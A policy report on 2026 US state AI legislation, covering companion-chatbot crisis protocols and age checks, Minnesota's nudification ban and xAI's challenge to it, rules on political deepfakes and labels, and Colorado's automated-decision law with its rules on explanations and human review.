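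In Oregon, when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, the chatbot must provide contact information and a link for 988, the national suicide and crisis lifeline. If the operator knows that the user is under 25, it may instead offer an accredited youth line where other young people provide support. If the user keeps expressing such thoughts, the chatbot must follow further steps that the operator has based on clinical best practice. When a teenager tries to end a conversation, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent replies that feign distress or loneliness.

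In Georgia, the operator must also refer the user to 988 or a comparable service, and must escalate if the signs are severe or keep recurring. The statute leaves the escalation steps to the operator. It would be risky for an operator to treat a passing thought as outside the protocol. The protocol concerns "severe harm", which the statute defines as significant injury, but it must also cover "related emotional crises". As in Washington, the chatbot must repeat its notice every hour and must not encourage keeping secrets from parents.

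None of the three statutes expressly requires the operator to alert a parent or call an ambulance. Operators must mainly detect the danger, avoid making it worse and refer the user to sources of help. A teenager who ignores that referral may therefore get little further help, unless Oregon's clinical steps or Georgia's escalation procedures provide it.

If the same user had claimed to be 19, the crisis protocols would still apply, because they cover users of every age, but the extra rules for minors might not. Washington's would apply only if the operator knew the user's real age or directed the chatbot to minors. In Oregon and Georgia, repeated references to ninth-grade homework in the conversation might be enough to show that the operator should have known the user was a minor.

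### California's audits and New York's toys

California passed SB 1119 by August 31, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10 along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. Lau and colleagues report that the act requires operators of companion chatbots to have a crisis protocol, give parents controls and let outside auditors check how safe the product is for children. Its requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, unless the act sets later dates.

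The audits are the main innovation. Under the other laws, regulators and parents depend largely on what the operator reports about itself, and a published protocol does not show whether the chatbot follows it. An outside auditor can check by posing as a distressed 13-year-old. How useful the audits are will depend on the auditors' access, their independence from the companies that pay them, and the consequences for a company that fails.

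In June 2026, New York's legislature passed further rules on companion chatbots and a five-year moratorium on AI-enabled toys for children, according to MultiState. Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bills. It is unclear whether she had acted on any of them by early December, so they can't be counted as enacted laws.

The chatbot laws allow the product and regulate its behavior, while a moratorium temporarily bans it. Toys fit the chatbot laws awkwardly. Oregon exempts a stand-alone device that acts as a voice-activated assistant, and a manufacturer might claim that a talking bear is one. Washington exempts a stand-alone voice assistant only if it doesn't sustain a relationship or produce output likely to elicit emotional responses, so many talking toys would not qualify. Washington's rules for minors would apply to those toys without any proof of age, because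 they are plainly directed at children. The case for a moratorium is that small children cannot make much use of a reminder that they are talking to software. The case against it is that five years is a long time in AI and a ban would also keep out safe toys.

### Age checks and parental control

Rules for minors are of little use if operators cannot tell who is a minor. Where the rules depend on whether an operator knows a user's age, the operator also has some incentive not to find out. Supporters of age checks argue that without them, a child can lose every extra protection by entering a false birth date.

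Brennen found that Republican-supported bills in 2026 were more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight, although states run by each party passed chatbot laws. The statutes examined here fit this pattern less neatly. Democratic-led Colorado requires operators to estimate the age of all their users. Republican-led Georgia requires an age check only before a user opens a feature that may generate sexually explicit content, though it gives parents more control over chatbots' relationship features. The final votes on Georgia's bill were 166 to 0 in the House and 44 to 1 in the Senate, according to PolicyRisk's *Georgia SB 540* (2026).

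Critics of age checks object first on privacy grounds. An operator cannot identify minors without checking adults too, and the usual methods require an identity document, a face scan or a record of online activity. For a companion chatbot, these checks could link a person's legal name to unusually intimate conversations. The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, argued that a law can push companies toward age checks even if it does not explicitly require them. If an operator has heavier duties once it "knows" a user is a minor, but cannot tell what counts as knowing, it may decide to check everyone.

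Georgia bars operators from selling the data they collect to check users' ages or using it for any other purpose. Operators may keep the data for 24 hours or "another specified time if permitted by law, whichever is longer", an exception that could weaken the limit considerably. Colorado's draft rules would prohibit operators from making a government ID the only way to prove age. They would permit cryptographic methods that show whether a user is a minor without revealing anything else.

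But the Colorado draft creates its own privacy problem. Operators would have to reassess a user's age from signals such as payment methods, behavior and the conversation itself, and could not use an inconclusive result to justify treating the user as an adult. To decide whether an operator had willfully disregarded a user's age, officials would consider whether it ignored recurring talk of high school, or a user who always played the child in parent-child conversations. These rules would catch many false birth dates, but operators would have to scan everyone's private conversations for clues about age.

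An operator can avoid the problem by giving every user the protections meant for minors. MultiState reports that some states apply their restrictions to all users for this reason. Adults then lose lawful features they may want, such as a chatbot that plays a romantic partner.

The free-speech objection is that age checks may deter adults from lawful conversations they would rather have anonymously, and that rules against praise or expressions of loneliness regulate what a chatbot communicates. Defenders can cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age verification on pornographic websites. That ruling helps Georgia more than Colorado, because Georgia's age check covers only sexual content, while Colorado's age estimates also cover ordinary conversation. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.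 In May 2025, the judge in Garcia's case declined to treat it as protected at that early stage. Both states' laws include a clause stating that they do not authorize content moderation that violates the US Constitution.

Whether to require parental controls is also disputed. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked Georgia's governor to veto SB 540 and pointed out that its members already offer parents tools for adjusting younger users' experience. Supporters of a mandate can reply that voluntary tools reach only the customers of companies that choose to offer them. Another concern is that parental controls could harm teenagers who turn to a chatbot because they cannot safely talk at home. Georgia's law partly addresses this concern, because the tools it lists control settings and screen time and do not include access to the conversations. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would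 go further than any of these laws by barring everyone under 18 from AI companions, according to Orrick.

Colorado will be an early test of how much companies can do to estimate users' ages. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists an October 26 hearing on the draft rules and a planned effective date of January 1, 2027. Operators must comply with the statute from that date even if the chatbot rules change or are late.

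### Twelve states, fourteen laws and a felony that was not enacted

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. MultiState's midyear tally counts 12 states that enacted chatbot laws, while Brennen's counts 14 laws.

The gap between MultiState's count and Brennen's is larger than it looks. MultiState says twelve states acted in 2026, but it names only eleven, and two of those are California and New York, whose laws date from 2025. At most ten of its states can therefore have passed their laws in 2026. Brennen counts 14 laws, all from 2026, with six from Democratic trifectas and eight from Republican ones. The nine states that MultiState names for 2026 include five Democratic trifectas (Colorado, Connecticut, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) and four Republican ones (Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska).

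Brennen's total includes one more Democratic state and four more Republican states than MultiState's list. The Democratic state may be Hawaii, whose bill was awaiting the governor's signature when MultiState published its list. The Republican states were probably added because Brennen counted "companion-chatbot or similar laws", which could include laws on chatbots in general, or on AI therapy, that don't regulate companions.

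Some reports also describe bills as they stood before amendment. Tennessee's SB 1493, enacted as Public Chapter 1066, requires only a study, according to the official caption reproduced by the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2026). The original bill would have made it a Class A felony to knowingly train AI to simulate human conversation or provide emotional support, and let people sue for $150,000 in damages. Engine reported that version as enacted. Another tracker's page, LegiList's *SB 1493* (2026), still describes the felony beside the word "enacted", which may explain how the mistake spread.

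TACIR, the state commission that must carry out the study, describes the bill in the same way, writing in a research plan that it "would have made it a felony" to train AI in certain harmful ways (TACIR, 2026). Under another plan (TACIR, 2026), the commission is to establish how large the risks to children are, how they arise from AI models and the way people use them, and which remedies would be most effective and feasible. The report is due on January 31, 2027, about a month after the laws in Washington, Oregon and Colorado begin to apply.

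## How do the new laws restrict sexual and political deepfakes?

Unlike the chatbot laws, which mainly protect users, deepfake laws protect people who may never have used the software, such as a student whose classmate turns her photo into a fake nude, or a candidate shown in a video giving a speech she never gave. The main new deepfake law from this period, Minnesota's HF 1606, applies to services that produce sexual deepfakes. It took effect on August 1, 2026, but a federal appeals court put it on hold two months later. Most state laws on political deepfakes are older, and courts have struck down California's and Hawaii's.

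### The maker, the platform and the tool

Deepfake laws can target the person who makes or shares an image, the platform that hosts it, or the service that supplies the tool. States first targeted the people who make or share the images. By June 2026, 48 states had laws against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, AI-generated child sexual abuse material or both, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law (New State AI Deepfake Law)* (2026).

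Laws aimed at individual offenders work only if someone can identify the offender. More than half of victims do not know who targeted them, according to testimony from RAINN, an organization against sexual violence, in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). A duty on platforms avoids that problem, but it starts only after publication, when other people may already have copies. A ban on the tool can prevent the image from being made, but it also affects people who would use the software lawfully.

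The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since May 19, 2026, it has also required platforms to have a process for removal requests and to take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request. Florida and Utah have their own removal laws. Advocates complain that platforms handle requests inconsistently and expect strong enforcement to require lawsuits, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026).

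If a student in Minnesota uploads a classmate's photo to a nudification app and later posts the result, HF 1606 applies to the app as soon as it produces the picture, even if nobody else sees it. The federal act applies to the student once the picture is online, and to the platform once the classmate asks for its removal. The federal act does not penalize the app for making the picture.

### What Minnesota banned

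In February 2026, three women told a Minnesota House committee that a man they knew and trusted had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. Another, Megan Hurley, said she had missed two months of work and gone into debt while recovering and helping to find the other women.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* applies to anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service. They may not let users access, download or use the service to "nudify" an image or video, or do it on a user's behalf. The law also bans anyone from advertising such a service. Its text never mentions artificial intelligence, so it could also cover ordinary editing software that is easy enough to use.

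Under the act, nudifying means altering or generating a picture of an identifiable person so that it shows an intimate part that the original did not. The result must also be realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that individual, so a crude cartoon would not qualify. A person can be identifiable from the picture itself or from personal information displayed with it, such as a name in a caption.

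The act exempts tools that require "technical skill", which it defines as a substantial application of individual technological or artistic skill and judgment in controlling the output. The maker of an image editor would therefore not be liable if an artist used it to paint a nude body by hand, but an app that needs only a photo and a click would be covered. A general image generator that produces a nude only after a user has spent hours defeating its filters is a harder case, because a court might not regard that effort as the kind of skill the exemption describes.

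The ban has no exception for consent. It also doesn't define how much a service must do to prevent misuse, so courts would have to decide whether a company "allows" nudification when a user gets around its safeguards.

A person shown in a nudified image can sue the service for up to three times the actual damages, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages, legal fees and a court order. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The state must spend the penalties on grants to organizations that help crime victims. Victims can sue in Minnesota if either party resides there, so a resident can sue an operator based elsewhere, though collecting money from an anonymous operator overseas would be difficult.

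MultiState describes HF 1606 as the first state law to ban nudification technology outright, though Texas and California had already passed laws aimed at operators of nudification services. The bill drew one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate, and the ACLU of Minnesota supported it (*HF 1606*, 2026). The Senate voted on April 29, but the attorney general's brief says the legislature passed the bill on May 4, just inside this report's period. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7.

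### xAI's lawsuit

On July 27, five days before the law took effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. xAI makes Grok Imagine, an AI tool that generates and edits images. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the 11 days after an image-editing feature launched.

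xAI argues that the act restricts speech according to its content and covers far too much. According to Fortune (2026), the company objects that the definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. Pictures of shirtless men or people in swimwear might then count. Gizmodo reports another of xAI's examples, an AI-generated picture of Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker and former New Jersey Governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. The company also points to the size of the penalties. If users generated 100,000 unlawful images, a business could owe $50 billion, according to the complaint as TechSpot describes it. That figure assumes the maximum penalty every time.

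The realism requirement weakens the sumo example, because few viewers would mistake the picture for a real photograph. The objection about consent is more serious, because an app appears to break the law even when an adult asks it for a realistic nude version of their own selfie, which harms nobody. *Minnesota's nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, also raises this objection.

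The state replies that the act regulates conduct, namely what a tool can do, and that xAI is not itself speaking when a user makes a picture. It cites an earlier case in which a court likened selling tools for breaking digital copyright locks to selling lock picks. If the court agrees that the law is content-neutral, the state has to show only that the law serves a substantial interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping nonconsensual nudes, so the dispute is mostly about how far the ban reaches.

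The weakness in the state's argument is that nobody can tell whether a service has broken the law without looking at what the picture shows. But xAI chose to challenge the whole law before the state had enforced it against the company, so it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones, and the state has good reason to forbid the most obvious uses of a nudification tool.

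US District Judge Donovan Frank has not ruled on these arguments. Frank refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the signing and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. Frank called the constitutional issues "complex", according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). Frank then refused to suspend the law during an appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (MLex, 2026).

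On October 2, the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals granted the injunction that Frank had refused. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* (Carmenaty, 2026). This was still the latest known ruling in early December.

In February, the same court left Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes in force because a state legislator, Mary Franson, had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The judges may have treated xAI's delay differently because it was much shorter, or because they thought xAI had a stronger constitutional case, but their one-sentence order doesn't show which.

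It is also unclear whether the order protects only xAI or all nudification services. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) describes the law as on hold. However, xAI originally asked for a ban on enforcement "against xAI", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). If the appeals court granted no more than that, other nudification services must still comply with the law.

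The law changed one product while it was in force. *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI said it had disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions on Grok Imagine there. xAI also reported moderating over 10 percent more image-editing prompts from the state. Its own policy already prohibited users from nudifying real people, which suggests that the threat of penalties made the company enforce its rules more strictly. It is unclear whether xAI kept the restrictions after October 2, and no penalty under the act is known.

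### Why sexual images raise a different question

The First Amendment protects much false speech, and courts protect political speech most strongly. Some sexual images are not protected. Minnesota's brief relies on two Supreme Court rulings, *New York v. Ferber* on child pornography and *Miller v. California* on obscenity. It also cites *Minnesota v. Casillas*, the 2020 ruling in which the state's supreme court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images without consent.

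These cases leave open whether Minnesota can ban everything HF 1606 covers. A fake nude of an adult may not meet the legal test for obscenity. *Casillas* concerned a real recording that had been shared, while HF 1606 also covers fake images that the user never shares.

A political deepfake does harm by deceiving voters, so a label or a quick rebuttal can at least partly undo the harm. A label helps the victim of a sexual deepfake much less, because the picture can humiliate and intimidate her even when everyone knows it is fake. Banning sexual deepfakes also restricts public debate very little, while a ban on political deepfakes can easily cover satire.

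### Political deepfakes: a label or a ban

States began passing laws on political deepfakes in 2019, and 31 now have them, according to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. Axios, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures, reported in August 2026 that 29 were in effect and that courts had permanently blocked the other two, California's and Hawaii's. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* counted 28 states in January. If its definition is similar to MultiState's, only about three more states passed such laws in 2026, so these laws contribute little to any acceleration in state AI lawmaking that year.

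Most of the states require a label. California's AB 2355, for example, requires the sentence "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to WashU Law's *Political Media*. Colorado also requires the file's metadata to identify the tool that created the deepfake and the date and time of creation.

The stricter model bans deceptive political deepfakes even if they are labeled. MultiState lists Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas under this model, while Axios lists all but Oregon. In Minnesota, a person commits a crime by sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election if they know it is fake and intend to harm a candidate's reputation or influence the result, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. Most laws of either type exempt news organizations and obvious satire.

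Laws that apply only before an election most often cover the last 90 days. Texas covers 30 days, and Maryland's ban applies all year. Public Citizen campaigns for such laws, and its *Tracker* gives the main reason to focus on the last weeks: a fake released days or hours before the vote leaves no time to expose it. A short period restricts less speech, but it does not cover a fake that spreads in the summer and is still believed by voters in November.

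Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Preventing voters from being deceived may well be a compelling interest, but a ban is hard to defend as narrowly tailored when a label or public correction would restrict less speech.

California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive election content. In 2024, a federal court blocked much of it because it was probably overbroad and suppressed protected political expression, including satire. Courts have since permanently blocked both AB 2839 and Hawaii's law on First Amendment grounds. A second California law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block political deepfakes. X Corp. challenged it, and a federal judge ruled in 2025 that Section 230 preempted it. X also argued that Section 230 preempted Minnesota's ban on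 election deepfakes. The judge rejected that argument but did not decide the First Amendment claim, so the ban remains in force without a final ruling on whether it is constitutional.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says in its *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* that a narrow labeling rule has a better chance in court than a ban. But Kuckuk (2025), testifying for the National Conference of State Legislatures in Vermont, said that labels have small effects, that research had not clearly shown they work, and that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it. A labeling law could then hurt an honest campaign that complies but not an anonymous account that ignores it.

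California and Hawaii have since turned to rules that do not single out elections. In July 2026, Hawaii passed a law against using deepfakes of people in advertisements without their consent. Its broader scope makes it look less like a restriction on political debate, but a campaign could still challenge it if the state applied it to a satirical ad about an opponent.

### Labels on other AI-generated content

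Part of California's AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosures on AI-generated images, took effect in early August 2026. A disclosure can be a visible notice or data stored in the file. MultiState's *2027 Legislative Session Dates* mentions watermarks, digital signatures and cryptographic records of a file's origin as possible subjects of state bills. Such records can help a platform identify a file automatically, but a screenshot of the image may not include them.

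Other 2026 measures cover advertising. MultiState reports that Pennsylvania passed a bill requiring advertisements to clearly disclose AI use that creates a false impression. California enacted disclosure rules for synthetic performers and AI-altered real estate pictures, and Wisconsin has a similar real estate law. Courts generally let states regulate commercial advertising more heavily than political speech, so these rules should be easier to defend than the election laws.

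By mid-June, New York's legislature had passed a bill on labeling AI-generated content. Like the state's chatbot bills, it can't yet be counted as law, because Governor Hochul isn't known to have signed or vetoed it.

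## What rules apply when software helps decide who gets a job, a home or a loan?

Laws on automated decisions regulate how businesses and agencies use software to judge people, for example by ranking job applicants, setting a tenant's deposit or scoring a borrower. In May 2026 Colorado, which had gone furthest in regulating these decisions, repealed its 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination before its requirements applied. Its replacement, SB 189, requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavorable ones and, where reasonable, have a person reconsider them. Connecticut and California passed narrower rules for employers.

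### Why Colorado replaced its act

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, required developers and users to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected trait such as race, sex, age or disability. Unequal results could have been enough to break the law, even if a company did not intend to discriminate.

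Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026) lists the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programs and impact assessments among the act's most controversial parts. Legislators tried to amend the act in 2025 but could agree only on a later start date, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. A working group set up by Governor Jared Polis then drafted a replacement. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a shift from prescriptive rules on how companies govern their systems to notices, plain-language explanations, human review and record-keeping. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* notes that the draft had more in common with the automated-decision rules in privacy laws than with the European Union's AI Act.

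On April 9, 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court to block the state's 2024 act. According to Jenner & Block, xAI argued that the act compelled speech, favored some viewpoints over others, regulated companies outside Colorado, used unconstitutionally vague terms and violated the guarantee of equal protection. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department, which was campaigning against state AI laws more widely, asked to join the case. The court allowed the department to join, and its complaint relied on equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

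On the state's behalf, Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause before the act's June 30 start, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted one on April 27. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that Colorado could not investigate or penalize violations that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

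Legislators introduced SB 189 on May 1, the Senate approved it 34 to 1 on May 7, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its sponsors came from both parties and included Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure on legislators, but they had been looking for a compromise since the previous year.

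The status of the case is less clear. HR Dive reports that xAI was to request an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days after Colorado adopted either rules to implement the 2024 act or a law to replace it. In a December hiring newsletter, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, Staney (2026) wrote that enforcement was still on hold under the April order. But that order concerned the 2024 act, and it may not protect companies that violate SB 189. Companies that assume it does are taking a risk, because SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027.

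### What went and what stayed

| | 2024 act (never applied) | SB 189 (from January 1, 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care for developers and users | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Looking for bias | Risk-management programs and impact assessments | Not required |
| Developers | Documentation, public statements and reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Documentation and notice of important updates for the organizations using the software |
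| Before a decision | Notice | Notice, which can be a prominent public posting |
| After an unfavorable decision | Reasons, correction of data and an appeal to a person where technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data and human review where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

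The 2024 act already included some form of the rights to an explanation, a correction and a human appeal. The main change is therefore that companies no longer have to look for discrimination and try to prevent it before anyone complains.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, employment, homes, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services. Insurers and health care providers have broad exemptions. The act applies to refusals, and to worse prices or terms if they would effectively limit a person's access. A landlord who offers a flat but demands an unusually high deposit could fall under it. The act has no minimum company size and also applies to nonprofits, as IAPP notes.

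Developers must tell the organizations that use their software its purpose, its known harmful uses, the categories of data they trained it on, and its limitations. They must also give instructions for monitoring it and reviewing its output. These duties apply only if the developer marketed, configured or sold the software to influence consequential decisions.

The maker of a general chatbot is largely exempt from the act if it does not market the product for consequential decisions, such as hiring, and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. An employer that used the chatbot to rank applicants anyway would probably still have to comply, because the exemption does not apply when someone intends the tool for a consequential decision.

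### How much influence the software must have

SB 189 covers software only if its output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a minimal factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the options. The act does not cover spell-checkers, tools that only summarize or translate applications for a human reader, or spreadsheets that need human analysis and do not use machine learning.

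Most employers that use AI say a person makes the final decision, so much depends on what counts as a minimal factor. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions. Under the first, a factor would be minimal only if its effect was trivial, regardless of whether other factors mattered more. Under the second, a factor could be minimal if other, independent factors played a significantly larger role.

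Suppose an employer bases 20 percent of each applicant's rating on an AI score and the rest on an interview. The first definition would cover the score, but the second might not. The score can still determine which of two closely matched candidates is hired, so the second definition could leave out some applicants who were rejected because of the software.

The department chose the second definition in a revised draft on October 6, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, the national business federation. The Chamber supported that choice but objected to an accompanying provision under which the state would presume that a person's score had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the score and the decision was consistent with it.

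Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful recruiter may reach the same conclusion independently, and that it reduces the incentive to have a human review at all. The first point is logically correct, but a rejected applicant cannot know what the recruiter looked at, while the employer can keep a record. So it makes sense to ask the employer for the evidence, provided an honest employer can produce it without much trouble.

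Weiser adopted the rules on November 19, but Staney says they were not yet final in early December. According to Staney, the state presumes that a score influenced the decision if the employer saw it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person deciding had enough time, expertise and authority and reviewed substantial other information. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples and interviews every candidate but also sees their AI scores. The state would presume that the scores influenced the decision, but the manager could probably prove otherwise. A manager who hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else could not rebut the presumption.

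An employer that rebuts the presumption does not have to give the applicant the explanations or reviews that the act otherwise requires for that decision. This is reasonable if a person actually assessed the application. But an employer may decide for itself that its assessment was good enough and never send the explanation, leaving the applicant unaware that there was anything to contest.

### What a company must explain

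SB 189 requires companies to describe the decision and the software's role in plain language within 30 days of an unfavorable outcome. The August draft rules from the Colorado Department of Law would require a much more specific explanation. A company would have to give the principal reasons, and a reference to its "internal standards" would not be enough. If one reason was a risk score, the company would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If a single fact led to automatic rejection, such as a credit score of 580, the company would have to identify that fact.

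The draft also covers inferences. If software rejected an applicant because of a socioeconomic status it inferred from their address and work history, the explanation would have to mention both the inference and the data behind it. Some employers may prefer to stop using such inferences rather than disclose them to applicants.

Under the same draft, a company would violate the act if it could not accurately explain the principal reasons for an outcome. This would seriously limit the use of software whose workings neither the employer nor the supplier understands. The requirement is the closest the new framework comes to a rule about which systems companies may use.

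Businesses objected most to the details. The August and October drafts both required companies to name each source of personal data, including data brokers, schools and former employers. Crenshaw argues that the act requires companies to disclose only the types, categories and sources of data, and that tracing every source through several suppliers may be impossible. Crenshaw also argues that disclosing scores could help fraudsters work out how a model operates. The Chamber also wanted at least a year to prepare after the final rules came out. Weiser's office kept the January date but indicated that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which does not bind future enforcement decisions.

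People can ask a company to correct wrong facts, but the act does not entitle them to a correction of opinions, predictions or scores. Correcting a fact could still change a score, because under the August draft the company would have to repeat the decision with the corrected data if the person asked for reconsideration. If the company had obtained the fact from someone else and had no documents to support it, the person's own statement would be enough to show that it was wrong.

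### What a human review involves

Under SB 189, the reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and must not simply defer to the software. The August draft adds that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. The draft would also bar automated decision-making technology from assisting with the review, and would require the company to keep a record of who carried out the review and why that person confirmed or changed the outcome.

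Companies must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the draft, the cost and the company's size would be weighed against the harm, and a review would be presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denied someone a basic human need. A company that refused a review would have to support its refusal with specific evidence.

Two of the draft's examples concern a tenant whose landlord declines to renew a lease because software predicts that the tenant will not pay rent. In the first, the software counted alleged lease violations but had no record that an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. The reviewer must consider the missing evidence. In the second, all the data is correct and the tenant has always paid on time, so the software may have malfunctioned. The reviewer must have the software checked and, if nobody can correct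 it, judge the tenant's evidence again from scratch. Losing a home counts as losing a basic need, so the landlord would find it hard to refuse either review.

A shopper who applies for a store credit card at the checkout gets a much more limited review. The reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked properly and the shopper's credit score fell below the store's threshold, and does not have to consider whether that threshold is fair.

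The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. SB 189 lets a lender use the federal notice instead of a separate one if it also contains the information Colorado requires. For an ordinary loan refusal, the main additions are therefore details about the software, its developer and its data sources, and the right to a review. The draft would make a bigger difference where federal law requires no notice. In one example, a bank that uses software to decide which customers' overdue credit card debts to send to collections would have to explain that decision.

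### Hiring, firing and layoffs in other states

From October 2027, Connecticut's SB 5 requires employers to tell job applicants about their use of AI in hiring. The hiring provisions are disclosure rules, which do not by themselves entitle applicants to a reason for a decision or a second review of it.

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", protects people who already have a job. It covers discipline and dismissal, and requires human review before an employer fires anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it a year after vetoing SB 7, an earlier bill with the same nickname.

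Colorado's act also covers decisions that end or reduce an opportunity, so it should apply to some dismissals. Under the act, the employee gets a human review only after the decision and only on request. California's requirement that the review come first is better for the employee, who may otherwise go weeks without wages before anyone notices a mistake. But it helps only if the reviewer looks at more than the software's conclusion.

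Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in federal WARN Act notices whether layoffs involved AI, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. The WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. Connecticut's disclosure rule informs officials but does not stop or delay any layoff.

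One of the AI bills that New York's legislature passed in June would require reporting on AI's effect on jobs, but Governor Kathy Hochul is not known to have acted on it.

Reports of layoffs caused by AI depend on how employers describe their own reasons. Staney cites figures from Challenger, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, which attributed 1,265 job cuts to AI in October 2026 and 20,992 in November. The jump probably reflects a few large announcements and how employers chose to explain them. An employer might blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds more modern than falling sales, or avoid mentioning AI because it expects criticism. A legal duty to report makes outright lying riskier, but it doesn't establish how much of a layoff AI caused.

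### A rejected applicant in three states

Suppose that in November 2027, when all these rules should be in force, an accountant applies for a job at a large retailer. The retailer's software gives her résumé 41 points out of 100. A recruiter opens the top 20 applications on the ranked list and rejects the rest, including hers, without reading them. The software has misread her work history and missed two years of experience.

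In Colorado, the applicant should first see a notice about the software, perhaps as a link beside the application form. Because the recruiter used the ranking to decide which applications to open, the retailer would struggle to show that her score did not matter. Within 30 days of rejecting her, the retailer must explain the decision and the software's role, and tell her about her rights. If the adopted rules keep the content of the August draft, the explanation would include her score and the data behind it.

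She can then ask for the software's name, its developer, and the types and sources of data it used. According to Staney, the adopted rules give the retailer 15 days to answer. When she finds the missing two years, she can have the record corrected and ask the retailer to reconsider. She can also request a human review. The retailer must acknowledge that request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, unless it can show that a review would not be commercially reasonable. The draft's examples of a basic need concern housing, and a single job may not qualify for the same presumption.

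If the applicant receives the explanation on day 30 and requests a review that day, the retailer can take until day 75 to answer. The August draft would suspend the rejection during the review "where possible", but an employer may well have hired someone else before the applicant received the explanation.

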